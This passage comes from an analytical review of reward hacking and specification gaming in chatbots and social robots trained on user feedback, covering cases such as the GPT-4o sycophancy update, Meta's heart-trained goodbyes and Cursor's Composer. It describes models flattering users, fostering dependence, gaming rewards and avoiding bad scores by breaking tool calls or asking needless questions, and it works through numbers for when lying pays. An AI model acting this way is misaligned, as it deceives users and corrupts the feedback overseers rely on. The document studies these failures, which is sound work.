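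El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from its trained version. People preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Training on a simulated audience therefore made the descriptions more appealing to real people too, although the experiment did not test whether false claims were the reason.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with the chatbot Claude. Some conversations had "disempowerment potential", meaning roughly that they could weaken a person's control over their own beliefs or decisions. Users appeared to rate these conversations favourably, at least in the short term. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favour replies of this kind.

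However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. Someone may give a thumbs-up because the chatbot was kind or solved a practical problem, despite the part that weakened their judgement. The study therefore supports the idea that real feedback can be gamed, but it does not show that this happened during training.

Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who evaluated their answers to factual and coding questions. The study provides direct evidence from real people, though in a setting with lower stakes. Williams and colleagues expect paid evaluators to be harder to manipulate than users, because the model usually has no information about the individual evaluator and can exploit only weaknesses that many evaluators share. This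 protection is weaker if evaluators chat with the model themselves, since they then reveal something about who they are.

### Engagement as a reward

Some companies want people to keep using their chatbot or robot, so they train it using measures of *engagement*, such as time spent in conversation, return visits and replies to the last message. Engagement has the same weakness as approval, because it depends on a state of the person that the robot can change. A companion robot could keep its owner talking longer by being good company, but also by leaving a question half answered or making its owner feel guilty about going to bed.

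Engagement can measure the intended goal less accurately than ratings do. People can object with a thumbs-down, but an extra ten minutes with the robot counts the same whether they stayed because they enjoyed the conversation or because the robot upset them. Helping the owner can even reduce the reward, as when a lonely owner makes friends and has less time for the robot.

Meta has optimised for engagement on a large scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind the characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, Meta compared each new version with the previous one for a week on randomly chosen groups of users, and seven of the eight new versions increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth, which is how regularly people engaged, and 19.4% in depth, which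 is how much they engaged if they did so at all.

The model did not learn directly from these totals. Trained annotators judged which replies were more engaging, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Other models predicted how users would react, for instance whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues found the user signals noisy. They used predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up only to select examples for the model to imitate, and they describe using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

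Version 12 shows one way this can fail. The reward model scored Version 12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on conversations from users, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The training had exploited errors in the reward model, so the company now aims to keep such win rates below 65%.

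A one-week trial with real users can catch this kind of error because it measures engagement directly. It would not catch a model that increased engagement by making people dependent or anxious, because that model would score well. To detect that, a company would have to measure something other than engagement, such as how people feel about their use a month later. Meta screened conversations and replies for safety, but its engagement gains do not show whether any character manipulated anyone.

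### Short and long horizons

A short horizon can stop a robot from repeating actions to collect praise, but it does not protect against flattery, which brings immediate reward. Liu and colleagues note that many methods for training language models on human feedback treat each prompt as independent, which in effect sets the discount factor γ to 0. Most of the harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues observed developed over one or two turns.

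A short horizon can even make deception more attractive, because it leaves out the moment when the person finds out. Suppose a false report that a booking succeeded earns 1 point now but leads to a complaint worth −5 ten steps later, while an honest reply earns 0. With a discount factor of γ, the lie is worth 1 − 5γ¹⁰, which is better than honesty when γ is below about 0.85. A robot that gave enough weight to the later complaint could learn not to lie.

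The same foresight can make it worthwhile for the robot to change a person gradually. Suppose the robot discourages its owner from calling a friend. She is annoyed and gives it 0.3 fewer points now, but she depends on it a little more and gives it an extra 0.1 points at every later step. The total value to the robot of discouraging the call is −0.3 + 0.1 × γ ÷ (1 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Value of the lie | Value of encouraging dependence |
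|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | −0.74 | 0.60 |

Lying brings the robot more reward than honesty when the discount factor γ is below about 0.85, and encouraging dependence does so when γ is above 0.75. With these invented figures, no value of γ makes honesty the best choice in both cases. A higher γ prevents the lie only if the owner discovers it and her complaint reaches the robot as a learning signal. If she blames the airline, lying brings more reward at every value of γ.

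A reward can also depend on future events when training optimises only one step at a time. Meta's training optimised single replies, but the reward used a prediction of whether the user would continue the conversation. A companion robot trained on single replies could likewise learn to keep its owner talking, if each reply earns points for making her stay.

There is little experimental evidence on longer horizons. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps and did not find significantly more harmful behaviour than with one or two. Training was unstable at that length, so they attribute the result to a weak method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. This prediction is plausible, but their experiments do not confirm it.

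## What happened to chatbots trained on their users

Companies have used the reactions of millions of people to train the chatbots they release. These cases involve real users rather than the simulated ones Williams and colleagues had to use, but most of the evidence comes from the companies, which rarely publish enough to determine whether a chatbot had learned a habit or a goal.

### Tay: repetition and learning

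Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It withdrew Tay about 16 hours later, after Tay had praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft had designed Tay to "engage and entertain people" through playful conversation and had promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Microsoft first explained the offensive posts by saying, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

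Many of those posts required no learning. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to get an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then started a game called "repeat after me", and Tay posted the remark. Tay's policy did not have to change between the two replies, because the user supplied both the words and the instruction to repeat them.

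Other posts were not repetitions. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay progressing from parroting users to generating offensive remarks. Tay may have picked up such remarks from users that day or from the public data Microsoft had used to train it. Fortune reported on launch day that Tay would also record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Those records could explain an offensive reply to someone who had sent Tay offensive material, but not the same reply to someone who had not. Asking a pre-launch copy of Tay the same questions would help separate these explanations, but Microsoft has published no such comparison.

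Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on 25 March. *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?* (Durusau, 2016) quotes him blaming a coordinated attack in which some people exploited a vulnerability. He said Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one. Lee did not identify the vulnerability, but flyingpenguin's blog post *Repeat After Me* argues that it was a scripted rule left over from ALICE, an open-source chatbot library, and so had nothing to do with learning. Microsoft has not confirmed this.

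Tay's posts are best classed as content copied from users, the training data or both. There is no sign that Tay posted insults because they led to some outcome, such as more replies.

### BlenderBot 3: learning in batches

Meta released BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022, for adults in the United States, to study how a chatbot could become more useful and responsible by learning from the public. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and say what was wrong with it. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) cites Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. Meta collected the feedback and retrained the model in large batches, so users could not change the model within a few hours.

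Some users were hostile. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) classed 60,128 of 227,637 conversations as adversarial because a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. When they trained a small version of the chatbot to imitate everything users had written, its estimated share of good replies fell from about 83% to 79%.

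Xu and colleagues got much better results by training a reward model, partly on the judgements of paid workers, and using it to sort the chatbot's past replies into good and bad examples. They also tested a way to remove feedback from users whose ratings too often differed from the reward model's predictions. Evaluators rated 94.4% of replies from the final version, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3% for the original.

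In one of their experiments, the small version picked up a clear unintended habit from the researchers' own examples, not from the public. To make it safer, they had trained it to answer unsafe messages with a stock sentence about the subject being sensitive. It became almost perfectly safe, but its estimated share of good replies dropped to 39.7%. The researchers explain that a model can overuse such a sentence even in harmless conversations. They brought the share back to 90.4% by varying the sentence and adding harmless conversations in which it counted as a bad reply.

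Xu and colleagues report no unintended goal in BlenderBot 3x. However, judging replies one at a time would not reveal a tendency that appears only over a whole conversation, such as prolonging it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, to make its default personality feel more intuitive and effective, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's written principles for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the updated model flattered users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's second account of the update, reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

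OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

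Two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together, as these invented figures show. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. The first change adds a thumbs signal, which scores them 0.5 and 0.8 and gets 30% of the weight. The second change lets the model use what it remembers about the user, which makes its flattery more personal and raises the thumbs score for flattery to 1.0.

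| Changes made | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.71 | 0.66 | Candid |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.72 | Flattering |

The primary signal scores the candid reply higher in every row, but in the last row that difference no longer decides the outcome. A developer who tested the two changes separately would have approved both.

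OpenAI has not published the real weights. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In its first account, OpenAI more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The two explanations are compatible, since people usually rate a reply before they know how its advice turns out. But OpenAI has not published results for an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed remains uncertain.

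None of the tests OpenAI required for release tracked sycophancy. Its offline tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who asks an ordinary question. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model, and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on those measures, so the good results were weak evidence that the model was better for its users.

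Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI chose the favourable data over the testers' impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days' exposure could affect many people.

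The update probably gave the model an unintended goal, pleasing the user in the moment. The model had learned more than a fixed phrase, since it encouraged anger in one conversation and doubt in another. But a broad habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to feel would produce much the same replies. A tester could distinguish the two by playing a user who is visibly pleased by criticism. A model that aims at approval should start to criticise, while one with a habit of agreeing should go on agreeing. OpenAI has reported no such test, and there is no evidence that the model would change its approach if agreeing stopped pleasing the user. The new system prompt reduced much of the harm without any retraining, so instructions could easily weaken the tendency.

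### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has published the kind of comparison that is missing for GPT-4o. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the model behind the Meta AI chatbot, varying only the weight given to users' heart reactions. The researchers wanted a chatbot that people liked more and that remained helpful and safe. Users give hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, so they trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

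| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight received about 13 hearts per 10,000 replies instead of 10. It also started ending conversations for no reason. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time.

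Users often give a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. In an example of the causal confusion described earlier, the reward model gave high scores even to goodbyes in the middle of a conversation, and training then made them more common.

Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to remain users. A 10-percentage-point increase in a person's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But the chatbot trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to close conversations. Training on a signal that correlated with long-term use in past data can therefore teach a model something quite different.

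The repeated goodbye is an unintended habit, since the chatbot kept producing it when it made no sense and the user kept typing. The researchers found the problem by reading replies and counting words. They limited it by giving hearts less weight, because the middle version did not repeat goodbyes this way, but they consider this kind of reward hacking an open problem. The higher-weighted versions were also more cheerful. It is harder to say whether that change was unintended, because Meta did want replies that people would love.

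### Composer: avoiding a bad score

Cursor makes software that helps programmers write code. Its model, Composer, can read files, run commands and edit programs. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company retrains Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, runs a set of tests and releases the result. Cursor wants Composer to make edits that users keep and don't complain about.

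Composer reads files and runs commands by writing *tool calls*, which are instructions in a fixed format. At first, Cursor discarded every training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to write invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a successful attempt gets a reward of 1 and a failed one gets −1. (Cursor has not published its figures.) If Composer has an 80% chance of success, its average reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the chance is only 30%, the average is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A broken call gets 0, so it improves Composer's average reward only on hard tasks.

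Broken calls could have become more common even though they were discarded from training and so could not be reinforced directly. Each recorded failure makes a genuine attempt at that kind of task less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, other responses, including broken calls, become more likely, and training never made broken calls less likely again. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, even an attempt with a 30% chance of success is the better choice.

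Composer also learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could lose points for bad code but not for code it never wrote. Cursor could not simply penalise questions, because a good programmer asks when a request is ambiguous. According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward function kept the incentive from ever reversing. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring data and changed the reward function to stop it, but has not published the new formula.

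Composer's broken tool calls and its questions both helped it avoid a bad score on work that might fail, and the broken calls appeared where this was most useful. This makes Composer a good candidate for an unintended goal. The behaviours are not evidence that it pursued such a goal flexibly, because retraining produced both and Cursor does not report whether the questions increased after it penalised the broken calls. They could also be two separate habits that difficult tasks trigger. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "deliberately" broke its tool calls, but they give no evidence about what happened inside the model and no figures on how often it did this.

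Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on real users, but is also harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the simulation shows that the score is wrong. Real users will object if they don't get working software, so each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report. Fast retraining also helps, since the model learns from reactions to its current behaviour and Cursor can release a correction the same day.

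This is convincing for failures that users can see, since a programmer will quickly notice a command that never runs. It is less convincing for the unnecessary questions, which can look like care, and Cursor found that problem in its own statistics. Jackson and colleagues also write that improving the reward must improve the model if the reward "truly captures what users want". In specification gaming, the reward fails to capture this. The GPT-4o update also had real users, and those in the A/B test seemed to like it.

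A mistake that surfaces a month later may also never affect the reward, because Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor reports that one round of this training increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The improvement seems real, though modest. But the figures come from Cursor, like everything else known about the case, and the company chose which failures to describe.

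### Companion apps that reward staying

The main doubt about companion apps is whether the behaviour their chatbots learn is unintended. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) state in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that the critical property to optimise in such chatbots is how engaging and entertaining they are.

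Irvine and colleagues left the language model unchanged. For each message, the model wrote four possible replies, and a reward model chose which one the user saw. Together, the two models still formed a new policy, because the same message could now get a different answer. In a 30-day trial with new users, the researchers compared three reward models with a version of the chatbot that had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users still active on day 30 |
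|---|---|---|
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. But in this trial, the reward model that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back. An app trained only to prolong conversations may therefore lose some users.

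Explicit ratings were much less useful to Chai. Users gave the top rating of four stars in 84.3% of cases, so the ratings left little to learn from. Choosing replies by their predicted chance of four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, less than the margin of error. The results warrant some caution because Chai tested its own product and the paper still has an "X" in place of several numbers.

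By the definition used here, a Chai character that keeps people talking has not acquired an unintended goal, because its designers wanted that outcome. A user who meant to chat for ten minutes and stayed for two hours may reasonably object to the company's aim. The character could still have learned methods its designers did not intend, such as making people feel guilty when they leave. Irvine and colleagues did not measure this. They report how long people stayed and whether they returned, but not which kinds of replies kept them there or how they felt afterwards.

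### Which replies users rate highly

Users' ratings contain information about quality. In the BlenderBot 3 data, independent judges said that 89.7% of the replies users had liked were good, compared with 82.5% of unrated replies. Complaints were less reliable. The judges said that 53.2% of the replies users had marked as nonsensical were good, as were 45.8% of those marked as inappropriate.

Tone also strongly influences which messages users reward with hearts. Han and colleagues found that users typically gave hearts to positive or encouraging messages, friendly endings and factual answers that seemed correct to them. Their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom react warmly to being refused. The extra hearts in the trial came mainly from role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship,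 which are close to what a companion robot does.

Sycophancy extends beyond one faulty update. A 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* compared how often people and 11 language models endorse what a user has done, for example hanging rubbish on a tree in a park. According to The Decoder, people endorsed users' actions 39% of the time, and the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher. The comparison does not show why the models were so agreeable. Training on ratings is a likely contributor, but the models also learned from large amounts of human writing.

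Some users notice when chatbots flatter them. In *LLM Sycophancy*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions and found people testing chatbots for inconsistency and comparing different chatbots' answers. But people who post about sycophancy are already suspicious of it, so the study cannot show how many others believed the flattery.

Ratings of Claude conversations suggest that users may not notice when their picture of reality has been distorted. Users tended to favour conversations that could weaken their control over their own beliefs or decisions. *Who's in Charge?* also examines conversations in which such harm appeared to have happened already. Users rated these well below average when their value judgements or actions had been distorted, but still above average when their picture of reality had been.

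One plausible explanation is that people can regret a message they sent on a chatbot's advice, while someone who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't know it is false. If so, a company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will get complaints about the message and approval for the false belief.

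## What is known from social robots

Physical robots have learned from far fewer people than these chatbots. The most detailed evidence comes from three field studies in which a robot's policy changed as it interacted with the public or with schoolchildren. Commercial robots provide much weaker evidence, because their makers advertise the effects of learning without explaining how it works.

### The robot that offered handshakes

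*Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with Pepper, a humanoid robot, in places such as a cafeteria and a department reception. Pepper could wait, look towards a person, wave, or hold out its hand for a handshake. When it held out its hand, it earned 1 point if a sensor under its glove registered a touch and lost 0.1 if it didn't. The other three actions earned 0.

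The robot Pepper gathered experience for about four hours a day and updated its network while it rested. The 2020 review *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* notes that this avoided pausing interactions for training. Pepper took 13,938 steps over 14 days, but the researchers do not report how many people it met.

Three volunteers then judged the trained robot's choices in 560 recorded scenes and accepted 90.7% of them. (The paper's reported accuracy of 95.3% also counts wrong actions that the robot did not choose as correct.) The robot had learned to wait when people were walking away or had their hands full, and to wave at people who were coming closer. Waving never earned a point, but it could draw someone in for a later handshake, and the discount factor γ of 0.99 gave that later reward nearly as much weight as an immediate one. The robot had learned to influence people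 in order to earn reward, in a way its designers were happy with.

An unwanted behaviour appeared when researchers varied the penalty for a failed handshake. If we ignore later rewards, offering a hand is worthwhile when the chance of success is above penalty ÷ (1 + penalty).

| Penalty | Chance of success needed | Behaviour of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | Always tried to shake hands |
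| 0.1 | 9% | Closest to the volunteers' judgement |
| 0.2 | 17% | Less close |
| 0.5 | 33% | Less close |
| 1 | 50% | Reluctant to shake hands |

Constant handshaking is specification gaming, because it scores well on a reward that does not penalize failed attempts. It looks more like a habit than a goal, since the policy offers a hand whatever the scene. Qureshi and colleagues found it by comparing five policies on recorded scenes, using people's judgement as a check separate from the reward.

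Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues later trained a second policy on the same experience (*Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world*, 2018). It was rewarded when another network correctly predicted whether people would shake hands, make eye contact and smile. In a public test, 51% of its handshake attempts succeeded, compared with 48% for the policy rewarded for handshakes and 17% for random actions. Each policy was tested on only one day, so a different lunchtime crowd could explain the small gap between the two trained policies.

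The second policy's reward was meant to produce good social behaviour, but its heavy penalties for wrong predictions favoured leaving people alone. They made the policy less likely to wave or offer its hand, because both actions change what people do next and so make people harder to predict.

### The tutor that a teacher could overrule

In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (2019), Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues tested a method called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) in two primary schools in Plymouth, England. Children aged 8 to 10 played a touchscreen game about what animals eat, while NAO, a small humanoid robot, gave them hints and encouragement.

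The robot learned from an adult with a tablet, not from the children's reactions. She could select actions for the robot. It also proposed actions and carried each one out after a short delay unless she cancelled it. The software stored each selected or approved action with a score of 1 and each refused action with a score of −1, along with the relevant features of the situation. It then proposed actions that had scored well in similar situations. In one session, the robot proposed congratulating a child whose snake had been eating a bird. Moments later the bird died, and the adult had the robot move a dragonfly towards a fly instead, as a hint.

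The robot's teacher trained it during sessions with 25 children, which took a little over three hours in total. The robot then worked without her with another 25, while a third group of 25 had a passive robot that only gave instructions at the start. The independent robot used only kinds of action that she had demonstrated, and its timing was similar to hers. Children with the supervised or independent robot discovered more correct food links during the game than those with the passive one. However, their gains on the knowledge tests did not differ meaningfully. On a scale where 1 would mean learning everything they had not known, the gains were 0.14 with the independent robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.12 with the passive one. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a random or hand-written policy might have done as well.

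The robot made more proposals than its designers wanted. It sometimes left the teacher too little time to judge them, and the share she accepted was no larger at the end than at the beginning. When the robot worked alone, it also used most kinds of action at different rates than she did. The researchers think their algorithm relied on some stored examples much more than others.

The teacher wrote in her diary in the third session that she was dismissing more suggestions than she wanted to, and in the sixth that she allowed few because she wanted to slow the game down. The software counted a refusal as evidence against the suggested action, so refusing a good suggestion to gain time could have taught the robot to avoid a good action. It is unclear how much this affected the final policy.

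These results show no sign of an unintended goal. The robot matched situations to stored examples and did not try to increase its total future approval. But SPARC treats silence as approval, which would be risky if a later version also learned how often to propose actions. Training could then lead the robot to overwhelm its supervisor with proposals, because more of them would count as approved while she was busy.

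### The companion rewarded for engagement and learning

Tega, the storytelling robot described at the start, learned for three months in 12 classrooms at three schools. Of the 67 children in the study, 22 had the version that adapted to them, over six to eight weekly sessions. On average, the policies it learned for two children agreed on the best kind of sentence in only about 21% of states. Children with the adapting robot learned more of the target words, moved more while listening, and had higher skin conductance, which Park and colleagues interpret as a sign of engagement. They report no unwanted behaviour.

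A robot rewarded for engagement can raise it without helping anyone, but Tega's reward formula limited this by giving equal weight to how engaged a child looked and what she said. If a child's expression is in the liveliest band but her retelling contains nothing that matches the story, the reward is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. If her expression is in the least lively band but she uses an unfamiliar word in grammar at her level, the reward is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 100 = 62.5.

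The reward still did not fully match the designers' goal, because a very lively child who repeated only easy, familiar phrases would earn the robot 50 points. The robot might have settled on easy stories that children enjoyed. It could not have done anything much worse, since its policy chose only which book to read.

*Development, Deployment and Evaluation of Personalized Learning Companion Robots* (Breazeal, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes a later reading companion that also learned to maximise engagement and learning. Sixteen were placed in classrooms and 12 in homes. At home, no teacher is present to notice if the books become too easy.

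### Companion robots on sale and in development

Panasonic launched Nicobo, a round, knitted robot that talks like a toddler, in 2023 and had sold more than 10,000 by mid-2026. Nicobo may ignore its owner, depending on what Panasonic calls its mood. Masuda Yōichirō, who leads the project, says it learns by spending time with its owner, gradually changes its actions and develops a particular way of speaking. He also says it does not do what its owner wants. Panasonic designed Nicobo to be contrary because its developers thought an obedient robot would not seem alive, though an owner might take this behaviour for a will of its own.

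Masuda's account fits several mechanisms. Nicobo could be adjusting a few settings, such as how often it answers, or collecting phrases it has heard. It could also be retraining a policy, but he does not mention this.

Familiar is a four-legged robot with a soft coat that moves but does not talk. Its maker was co-founded by Colin Angle, who also co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba. He unveiled Familiar in May 2026, and Salon's *AI-enabled pets are here. Does anyone want them?* reports that he expects to launch it in 2027. According to Fox News, the company says that Familiar will remember its owner's routines, become more distinctive over time and run its AI on the robot itself. Angle claims that the owner's behaviour will shape something like a personality, according to The Next Web's *The man who put a Roomba in every home*.

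The most specific of these claims is about memory, which could make Familiar behave differently in each home even if its model never changed. Running the model on the robot affects who can see the data, but the model may or may not change as a result. It is unclear from the company's published claims whether Familiar will also adjust its settings or retrain a policy.

Angle told The Robot Report that the robot Familiar might nudge its owner to take a walk when she has spent too long scrolling on her phone. That is an intended goal. If the robot also learned from being stroked, and she usually stroked it after a nudge, it could learn to seek attention instead. A tester could check for this by seeing whether it also interrupts her when she is reading a book or talking to a friend.

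A robot can appear to pursue an unintended goal when it is following a script. In *Off Script*, Michaelis, Cagiltay and colleagues (2023) studied a robot reading companion that families had at home for four weeks. If a child tried to stop before reaching her reading goal, the robot told her how much time was left and asked whether she still wanted to stop. It also mentioned books they had read together. The researchers had written the robot's comments in advance and programmed the reminder, so the robot had not learned to prolong the session.

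### Why there is no documented case

None of these studies or product accounts describes a released social robot that acquired an unintended goal from its users. Pepper's constant handshaking comes closest, but it came from an experimental policy and was probably a habit rather than a goal. Three field studies and a few makers' claims are far too little evidence to conclude that it has never happened.

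The best-supported explanation for the lack of cases is that few social robots learn much while in use. Qureshi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that most were preprogrammed or at least partly remotely controlled. Senft and colleagues explain that learning by trial and error is hard to use around people because it takes many attempts, simulators do not reproduce human behaviour well enough to replace those attempts, and people who lose trust in a robot after a mistake often do not regain it.

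Social robots also collect data slowly. Pepper averaged about 1,000 steps a day, and Tega had fewer than half that many learning steps per child in three months. In the word-guessing experiment by de Greeff and Belpaeme, each person played 50 games with the robot, while simulated learners may play thousands. This slow pace protects a robot that learns from one household much better than one that learns from the pooled data of a whole fleet. If 10,000 companion robots each sent their maker ten reactions a day (an invented figure), the maker would collect about seven times as much data in one day as Pepper did in two weeks.

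A narrow choice of actions explains less, because Pepper developed an unwanted behaviour with only four actions. It does rule out elaborate manipulation, since a robot that can only choose a book cannot make a child feel guilty for leaving.

The remaining possibility is that cases have occurred but nobody has reported them. We know about the sycophantic GPT-4o update largely because OpenAI described it, and about Composer's broken tool calls because Cursor did. A family whose robot has become demanding usually cannot compare it with an earlier copy, and would have trouble telling a learned goal from a scripted mood. Nobody has a good way to estimate how many cases go unreported, so this explanation is hard to weigh against the others.

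### How far the chatbot evidence carries over

The basic mechanism carries over to robots, because training favours whatever raises the learning signal, whether the policy produces text or moves an arm. But the rates do not carry over, so nobody can infer how often a companion robot would flatter its owner from how often a chatbot flattered simulated users.

Robots usually have fewer users than chatbots but can observe each of them more closely. Meta's users gave hearts to very few replies. Pepper, however, received a signal after every attempted handshake, and Tega's camera followed the child's face throughout the story. A robot that treats expressions as reward can learn from people who never decide to rate it, but it can also misread those expressions, since an animated face may be excited or upset.

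A robot's body gives it more ways to influence its own feedback. In half of de Greeff and Belpaeme's sessions, the robot looked at the animal it wanted to learn about and said it was interested. People adjusted their teaching, and the robot learned faster and better. De Greeff and Belpaeme had programmed the robot to use these cues to fill gaps in its knowledge. A robot that learned for itself when to use them, and was rewarded for the number of correct guesses, could learn to ask for animals it already knew.

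Even a simple goal can lead a robot to cause physical harm. When something touched Pepper's outstretched hand, the robot closed its grip, and Qureshi and colleagues write that the object was "hopefully the person's hand". A stronger robot that gripped too often could injure someone, whereas too many goodbyes from a chatbot are only irritating. Most harm from a chatbot's conversation depends on the user acting on its words, so the user has a chance to stop.

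People also become attached to robots that have learned little or nothing about them. In the home study by Michaelis and colleagues, children sometimes apologised to the scripted robot after bumping into it. One Nicobo owner, whose grown children have left home, says it calls her "Mama" and is like a third child. Attachment could make owners slower to correct a robot or more reluctant to reset it, though these studies did not test that. Michaelis and colleagues also cite a six-month study of Vector, a small home robot, in which attachment had formed by the second week but then faded.

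### When a rated language model supplies the voice

The chatbot evidence applies most directly to robots that speak through a language model, which researchers are already building. *PEBRE* (2026), which describes a computing add-on for Pepper, cites projects that connect the robot to language models. *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines language models with human feedback to produce gestures. Panasonic plans to add a language model to Nicobo's cloud service, although Masuda wants the robot to keep talking like a two-year-old, which would make persuasive flattery harder.

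A robot whose language model was trained partly on users' ratings can flatter its owner on the first day, before it has learned anything from her. The tendency comes from ratings that other people gave to text, perhaps years earlier and for another company. The robot's maker may have chosen a safe reward for its movements and still know little about the rewards used to train its language model. A test of the robot's own learning would miss the problem, because that learning did not cause it.

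The owner may also be unable to correct it. If the language model is fixed and she scolds the robot for agreeing with everything, the robot can at most save her reaction as a note for the model to read later. But the model's supplier could change the behaviour of every connected robot overnight. Any robot using the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have become more flattering until OpenAI withdrew that version.

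A robot also has information that a text chatbot lacks. Its camera may show that its owner looks lonely, and its memory may include what comforted her last week. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, so a model that seemed acceptable in a chat window needs another test with the robot's cameras and memory connected. Testers can also replace the robot's language model while leaving its memory and movement policy unchanged. If the robot stops flattering people, the first language model was probably responsible. If it still follows its owner from room to room, testers should look for the cause in the movement policy or the memory.

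## What a robot says about its own aims

A tester who wants to know why a robot tutor prolongs its lessons could simply ask it. The answer is evidence only if a tutor that has the suspected goal would be more likely to give it than a tutor that doesn't. In numbers,

odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of the answer with the goal ÷ chance of the answer without it)

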